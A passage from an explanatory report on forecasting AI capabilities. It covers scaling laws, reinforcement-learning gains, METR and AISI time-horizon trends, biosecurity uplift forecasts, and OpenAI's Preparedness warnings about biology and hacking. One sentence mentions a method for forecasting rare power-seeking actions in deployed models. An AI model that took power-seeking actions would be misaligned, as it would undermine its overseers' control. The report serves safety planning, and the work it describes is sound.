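| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the right-hand column stay close to zero until the token probability passes 70%, then rise steeply, while those in the left-hand column change gradually throughout.

However, this explanation does not cover every case. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous measure based on probabilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the measure would not enable a model with fewer layers to solve the task, though it is unclear how many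 practical abilities have so strict a requirement.

Chance can also produce jumps in scores. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers can repeat a run with a different random "seed". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this for models learning addition, then tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, an apparent breakthrough may only mean that the larger model landed in the better group. Even a perfect forecast could then give the developer only the probability that its one expensive run would produce a model with the ability.

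### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the problem in the 2024 paper, using five model families and 12 benchmarks to trace where predictability disappears on multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely models' results tracked their training compute. When they used the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75. That figure fell to about 40% when they used the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed answers, and it fell further when they scored answers simply as right or wrong.

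Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other possible text. A larger model raises the correct answer to 4%, as a scaling law would predict, but raises the wrong answer to 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. To forecast accuracy, a developer would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

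Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes wrong answers into account, but it made their forecasts worse on several tasks, including MMLU, where the relative error rose from about 1% to about 20%. This matters for forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP-Bio.

### When harm depends on the threshold

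A smooth underlying measure isn't always enough for a safety requirement, because harm often doesn't grow smoothly with it. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten stages and fails unless all of them succeed. The table above then also describes the attack. A model that completes each stage 70% of the time rarely gets through, while one that completes each stage 95% of the time usually does. The network's owner suffers the harm only when the whole attack succeeds, so the jump in the right-hand column matters to the owner even if a smooth improvement produced it. Snell and colleagues make the same objection to the mirage argument, saying that the measure of interest may itself be discontinuous in many settings that matter for policy.

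The smooth measure is still useful, because a developer could forecast the success rate per stage and use it to calculate the chance of a complete attack. But if the forecast is 85% per stage and the actual rate is 90%, the calculated chance is 20% when the real one is 35%. The calculation also assumes that the stages are equally hard, that their outcomes are independent and that the model cannot retry. Most importantly, someone must already have identified the stages and measured them in small models. Researchers who find a smooth trend behind a known jump already know which ability to look at.

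*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may improve smoothly on average and still fail catastrophically in rare cases that are critical for safety. A scaling law fitted to average performance gives no information about those cases.

### Forecasting from models that cannot yet do the task

Two groups have tried to predict abilities from models that score near zero. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task. These models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in training, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning examples made this happen even earlier. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

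They tested the method on four benchmarks for which the answer was already known. The estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss and often much closer, and some used only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. But an error of 0.1 is not small, because by the Chinchilla formula, models somewhat smaller than Chinchilla need about ten times the compute to reduce their loss that much. The method is also designed to predict when an ability will appear, not how good the model will then become.

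The most accurate long-range predictions come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), which gives small models part of the solution. In one version, the prompt contains the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and raising the hint level has roughly the same effect as using a larger model. The researchers fit one formula to model size and hint level together, then set the hint level to zero to predict how a large model will do on the original test.

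Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a family of models that the open research project Marin trained for scaling experiments. Marin had predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2% using 300 times less compute, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, its description of one of the models. The largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was much harder to predict. It scored 25.9%, and a standard scaling law's prediction was 12 points too low even when the fit included models trained with a tenth of the largest model's compute.

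Without hints, Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K until they reach a tenth of the target model's compute. When they are shown half the words of the solution, all but the very smallest score above 7%. The version of the method that uses a stronger model as a helper predicted the target's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, based on models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also forecast scores for finished models in the Qwen and Gemma families on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across these forecasts and those for GSM8K, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard law. In the most extreme case, the model scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, while the standard law, which was based on only two small models, predicted a score close to 100%.

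These results are strong, but the large models already existed, so this was a test on past cases and not a forecast registered in advance. Delphi is also the only one of the five families that researchers built as a scaling ladder. Random seeds had a large effect on accuracy. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most compute levels but 10.2 with one run at each, so a developer would have to pay for extra runs to get the lower error.

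*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy later in training from its accuracy earlier in the same run. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. Because this method needs data from the run itself, it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than to writing requirements before the run starts.

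*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given pretraining budget. This upper boundary is closer to what a safety team needs than an average, because the team mainly worries that a model will be stronger than expected. Boundaries fitted to earlier models still fit later models well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the old boundary.

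### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Some tested forecasts extrapolate much further than others. The table gives the ratio of the target model's compute to that of the largest model used to make the forecast.

| Forecast | Ratio of compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues: when an ability appears | Up to 4 | Within 0.1 in loss |
| Krajewski and colleagues: 12 benchmarks, small models above chance | Up to 6.7 | 0.5 to 5.6 points |
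| Bhagia and colleagues: 8 multiple-choice tests | About 80 and 200 | About 4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K, standard law | 1,000 | 13 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K with hints | 1,000 | Less than 3 points |

The errors don't grow steadily with the compute gap between the small models and the larger one, because the tasks and methods differ. The size of the gap seems to matter less than whether the small models' results give any signal. When the signal is clear, predicting scores at about 100 times the compute looks realistic for familiar tests. The case for predicting at 1,000 times depends on GPT-4's coding forecast and one mathematics test.

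Developers can convert these errors into safety margins. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of missing a threshold crossing needs a margin of about 15 points. The standard law's median error of 21 points would require a margin of more than 70 points, and almost every planned model would trigger the requirement. These margins depend most on rare large errors, but Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated prediction intervals.

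The forecasts in the table cover school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and short programs, and none concerns a dangerous ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, though they consider it worthwhile and suggest letting a model continue from partway through another agent's successful attempt. The method needs a verified solution to every problem. Someone would have to write complete solutions for a test of weapons-related skills and keep them secret, and there may be no solution to give for an attack that nobody has carried out.

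Other researchers have forecast dangerous behaviour from release dates rather than from smaller models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's release date to predict a general rating of its quality, then uses that rating to predict benchmark scores, including those on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. This method estimates how well the best models available at a certain date will score, but a developer can't use it to predict how a particular change in its data or compute would affect hacking.

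*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting how risk grows as more people use a model. The behaviours it covers include power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If a few thousand test requests produce no harmful answer, the method estimates whether millions of requests would. It requires testing a trained model, so it can inform the decision to release a model but not the decision to train it.

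Studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the results of past studies to fit a formula that predicts this "uplift" from public benchmark scores, with a different set of benchmarks for each danger. For biological risk, these might include graduate-level biology exams. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the benchmark scores would themselves be forecasts. The developer would have to predict loss from compute, accuracy from loss, and harm from accuracy. Each step would introduce error, and there would be only a few uplift studies from which to estimate the last step.

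## How far do post-training and tools carry a model past its pretraining forecast?

Most scaling laws describe a model at the end of pretraining, but developers improve it substantially before anyone uses it. On some tests, the improvement is as large as they would get from 20 times the training compute. Researchers can forecast part of this gain, mainly in mathematics and for short extrapolations. A hazard analysis based only on a pretraining forecast therefore tends to underestimate the finished model's capabilities.

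### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. But RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

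A developer or user can also spend more computation each time the model works on a task. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and submit one. If it solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. This helps an attacker, who can often see at once whether an exploit has worked. It helps less with an essay or a research plan, because somebody has to pick out the best attempt.

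*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures such gains in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the leader's favor. Suppose one agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and an equally good agent makes one. The odds are ten to one that the best of the eleven attempts comes from the first agent. Using ten times the compute on independent attempts therefore adds 400 points if someone can identify the best attempt. An agent that builds on its earlier attempts may gain more.

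Tools are the other source of later gains. A scaffold is a program around the model that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and the model fixed about 33% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test. It fixed 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. High-scoring public scaffolds often use extra computation and instructions written for that test, so better tools probably don't explain the whole difference.

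### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques improve scores on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with an enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that would produce the same score without the enhancement:

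CEG = C′ ÷ C.

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, chose one. Together they beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was therefore more than 26.

Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own but calculated such figures from published results. These are some of them:

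| Enhancement | Tests | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | Above 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Several reasoning tests | Above 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Short programs | Above 10 | None | About 80 times |
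| Choosing among 100 solutions | School mathematics | Above 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Hard mathematics | Above 67 | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a CEG above 5. In the earlier example based on Krajewski and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute raises a model's benchmark score from 50% to 71%. On the same curve, a CEG of 5 raises the score from 50% to 65%, and a CEG of 20 raises it to 75%. Even the smaller gain would use up the 15-point safety margin that the most accurate long-range forecasts seemed to allow.

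The figures are rough, though. Researchers tend to publish results from tests on which their technique does well. A CEG can also be very large just because extra pretraining barely helps on a test. One extrapolation gave a CEG of 1.2 million for a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with newer models. A CEG has no meaning for tasks that a model can't attempt without tools.

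A developer also can't multiply the gains from separate enhancements to get their combined effect. For tool use, step-by-step reasoning and choosing among solutions, that would give 20 × 9 × 26, or almost 4,700. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, but found too few studies to measure them. Larger models often benefit more than smaller ones, so a gain measured on a small model may underestimate the gain on a larger planned model.

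This survey predates the first reasoning models. Developers now routinely build step-by-step reasoning and instruction training into their products, so a current model's score already includes these gains.

### Flat loss and longer tasks

Post-training and tools together now have a large effect. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads OpenAI's loss series as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the time horizons METR measured grew enormously over most of that period.

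METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to the model's success rate against those times, and finds the point where it crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would have missed nearly all of this increase of about 61 times.

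The exact ratio is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, it would still be 49 times GPT-4's. A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to performance on tasks that a model must complete almost every time. The loss series has problems too, such as the change of tokeniser. The two series also can't show how much of the gain came from each of RL, longer reasoning and tools.

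GPT-4 probably already had part of the ability. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's essay that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led the company to develop that ability deliberately and create its reasoning models. A hazard analyst in 2023 could have noticed this early sign, but would still have needed to estimate how far the company could develop it.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues tried to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

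pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B).

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it over the rest, and the later results followed it closely. The estimated ceiling was a pass rate of 64.5% when they fitted the curve to the first half and 65.5% when they fitted it to the whole run. The difference is within the 2-point error margin they derived from three repeated runs at a smaller scale.

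But the test was easier than its length suggests. For this run, M was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. By the formula, the model had already made about 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours, and the next 50,000 could add at most about 3 points. The choice of curve still mattered. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining loss, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data, and 74% when Khatri and colleagues left out the results before 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% with or without those results.

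Such a forecast also applies to only one training recipe. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If a developer had discovered this improvement after making its forecast, the forecast would have been 9 points too low. Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes do better with little compute but have lower ceilings, and that some popular ones become unstable in long runs. Their main test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results provide little evidence about how RL on mathematics would affect other skills, such as hacking.

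Later work confirms that short extrapolations are safer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found them highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but more variable for coding and planning. Most RL runs stop before the curve begins to level off. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider estimates of the ceiling from these runs unreliable, so they use a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. This works over a limited range but can't show where the gains will end.

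Shen and colleagues also come closest to a forecast that a developer could make before pretraining. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them with RL on chess puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of the two stages. A model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. Combined with a Chinchilla-style formula for loss, these findings let a developer estimate a model's final score before training it. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

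Shen and colleagues trained their chess models on one kind of task with one fixed RL method, whereas a frontier developer changes both from one model to the next. They also found that the best share of compute to use for RL rises with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one small model. If this holds for frontier models, a growing part of their ability will come from RL, which pretraining forecasts leave out.

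### How much a base model reveals

A developer can test the base model after pretraining and before RL begins. How useful this is depends on whether RL mostly strengthens existing abilities or creates new ones.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that RL mainly makes models more likely to succeed at tasks their base models can already do. RL-trained models do better than their base models when both get only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models often catch up when both get many. If this view is right, testers could sample the base model many times to find most of the abilities that RL will strengthen.

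*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that most of the improvement from RL came from finishing within the permitted length and giving correct answers more reliably. It counted the problems that a model solved after RL but that its base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts, then subtracted those where the reverse was true. Few remained, even though this test can count a problem as newly solved when the base model could already solve it occasionally. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

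Greater reliability can be dangerous by itself, as in the earlier example of a ten-stage attack. A tester who recorded only that the base model could sometimes perform each stage would miss the gain in reliability.

Shen and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because they suggest testers could miss abilities that RL later brings out. RL strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples it 256 times has only a 2.5% chance of seeing a success. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the worst case, improving much on a base model requires exponentially many checked answers, but this doesn't rule out large gains on ordinary tasks.

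Base models still provide useful evidence. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after RL too. Models already trained with RL may provide better evidence. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that, among problems two small base models rarely solved, separate RL runs tended to improve performance on the same ones. Results from existing RL-trained models predicted these gains better than signals available without an RL run. For a new base model, a developer would have to do a first RL run to get this evidence.

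### Predicting agents from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of the best available models from either pretraining compute or release date, which also partly captures improvements in methods, rather than modelling each training stage separately. They tried six forecasting methods, using each input to predict benchmark scores in three ways: directly, through Elo ratings based on users' preferences, and through a combined score on other benchmarks.

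They tested the methods on 38 existing models by fitting each one to older models and predicting newer ones. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were as follows:

| Route to the benchmark score | From pretraining compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score was most accurate, but many frontier models lacked the results needed to calculate it, so Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings. Some test periods covered only two months, and the tests used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks.

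In February 2025, they predicted scores for January 2026. "Low elicitation" means their own simple scaffold, and "high elicitation" the best public ones.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The 33-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is more than three times the typical error in their tests. A developer would have to predict how good both the model and the tools will be.

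The SWE-bench forecast is hard to score fairly because the benchmark proved unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model whose correct solutions failed all these tests could score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise scores. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that 100% was attainable, and their high forecast of 87% was above what a capable model could reliably score.

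They also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the shift to longer reasoning. METR's figures show how such a shift can change a trend. Its January 2026 analysis found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes at the slower rate would have predicted about 78 minutes by GPT-5's release, little more than a third of the measured value.

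Zhang and colleagues fitted upper boundaries that already allow for post-training, but they found large differences between models trained with similar compute. Their boundary did not hold for mathematics, a subject in which RL works well because a program can easily check answers.

### A second hazard analysis before reinforcement learning

A developer can't close this gap before pretraining, but it can analyse the hazards again before each large RL run, as functional safety engineers do when a system changes. OpenAI now has guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments that a run is acceptably safe) before RL.

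The evidence is better after pretraining because the base model exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error in forecasting a base model's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the error in forecasting the later gain has a standard deviation of 15. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation before pretraining is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. With the 1% limit used earlier, the developer needs a safety margin of 42 points. Once it can measure the base model, only the 15-point error remains, and the margin falls to 35. If early results from the RL run reduce that error to 6, a margin of 14 is enough. At every stage, the developer must also add the average gain it expects to the base model's score.

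The early results have to come from well into the run. If extrapolation is reliable only up to twice the compute already used, a developer can't forecast the full run from a pilot that used a hundredth of the planned compute. The developer would have to pause the full run, perhaps halfway, and test the model for the dangerous abilities at issue, because a rising mathematics score may not reveal them.

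A second analysis can still change which tasks the developer uses for RL, how it isolates the agents and whether the run goes ahead. It comes too late to change the pretraining data, so the developer still needs the first analysis for that decision.

Even after RL, other people may build better tools for the same model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a buffer by applying safeguards below the level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 practice as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and can restrict access. A developer that publishes the parameters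 loses this control, so it must allow for later improvements before release.

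## How have forecasts of dangerous capabilities turned out?

AI models have mostly done well on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill sooner than forecasters predicted. But one group predicted that AI would help novices in a laboratory far more than a trial later found. OpenAI has twice warned that its models were approaching a dangerous level, once in biology and once in hacking, and within two months of each warning it launched a model that it treated as having reached that level. When GPT-6 Astra later reached a higher level in hacking, OpenAI cited no forecast made before the test results.

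### Virology tests and laboratory work

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. FRI asked when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses problems that come up when experiments go wrong. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. Models could probably also give strong long-form answers about creating biological threats by then, another ability in the survey.

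The typical forecast for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was at least five years too late. A developer that had used that forecast to schedule biology safeguards would not have had them ready in time.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models available in summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells.

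Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the comparison between them is noisy.

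The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, about four people succeeded with language models and five without. Even if models raised the true success rate to 10%, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes about one time in ten. But the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high for those models and tasks, because a true rate of 27% would almost never produce so few successes.

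The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found a larger benefit from AI than Active Site did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills. Models may help more with planning than with handling cells.

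### From a passed test to an epidemic

FRI's experts also estimated how AI passing the test would affect the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the VCT.

If the earlier forecasts are taken literally, o3's result should have multiplied the estimated risk by five. But in the Active Site trial, which took place after that result, 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The comparison is loose because they were a different group, their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and some may not have known about o3's score. Still, it suggests that forecasters find a test result more alarming when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved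 it.

The respondents also expected outbreak risk to rise much less than laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. In that scenario, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An attacker needs motive, materials and time as well as skill, and safeguards can remove some opportunities. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

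Nobody can check these estimates against events for a long time. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 86% at an annual risk of 1.5% and 97% at an annual risk of 0.3%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone decide between the two figures. Researchers therefore judge forecasts by test scores and laboratory trials, which produce results sooner but measure only part of the hazard. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the relationship between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question.

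In a hazard analysis, a threshold based on a test score can therefore trigger safeguards at a very different time from one based on how much a model helps novices. A developer that used the VCT score would have applied safeguards by April 2025, perhaps before they were needed, but one that waited for clear proof that a model helps novices would not have got it from the Active Site trial.

### The speed of progress in hacking

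AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

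Extrapolations of the trend depend heavily on the doubling time. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours would take about 4.9 more doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview has already succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 has succeeded on every attempt at five of them. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and this limit understates what they can do. Six tasks, with few human timings, are too few to establish a horizon of eight hours, but the results are hard to reconcile with the older trends.

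AISI calls its exponential fit an imperfect model and states that it is "not a future prediction". Planners may still have treated it as a forecast, because AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare.

The February estimate was also less certain than it looked. When AISI left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model determined the result. But this check doesn't measure how far the next model will depart from the curve, and the next two departed from it a lot. A developer that used the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months as its forecast error would have set its safety margin too small.

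METR's software tasks provide a partly independent check. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, or every 4 months when Mythos Preview is included. METR's older trend was also too slow, as GPT-5's 50% horizon was almost three times what that trend implied. The two organisations use different tasks and slightly different sets of models, so their agreement makes it less likely that rapid progress is an artefact of one test suite. AISI is unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

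A forecast based on release dates can also miss improvements between versions of the same model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both exercises use small, undefended networks and begin after the attacker has gained access. AISI therefore doesn't claim to know how models would perform against defended systems, or when they will reach any particular capability threshold.

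### OpenAI's warnings about High capability

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The two relevant here are High and the level above it, Critical. The table compares OpenAI's public warnings with the launches that followed.

| Ability and level | Warning | Launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 |
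| Hacking, High | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 |
| Hacking, Critical | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 |

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach this level, but gave no date or probability. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected some successors to o3 to reach it. OpenAI had already put early versions of its planned safeguards into o3 and other models below the threshold, which let it correct problems in its review of suspicious requests. It therefore had tested safeguards to activate when it released ChatGPT agent a month after the announcement.

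The warning about hacking came after a steep rise in scores. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) links the increase to models' ability to work longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. OpenAI committed in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) to plan "as though each new model could reach" High, the level at which a model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

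Eight days after the warning, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) placed the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the High threshold. OpenAI still expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future", and it released GPT-5.3-Codex seven weeks later.

OpenAI's warnings were useful, but they are weak evidence that a developer can forecast dangerous capabilities before pretraining. OpenAI tests its models during training, and the models it launched within one or two months of the warnings were probably far along in development when it published them. It may therefore have based the warnings partly on early results from those models. The warnings gave OpenAI time to prepare request filters and restrict access, but probably not to change the pretraining data.

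OpenAI also decided for itself whether its warnings had come true. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) makes the same concession about hacking. Chief executive Sam Altman nevertheless described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had established only that it could not rule the level out. That was a good reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't confirm the prediction the way o3's score refuted the VCT forecasts.

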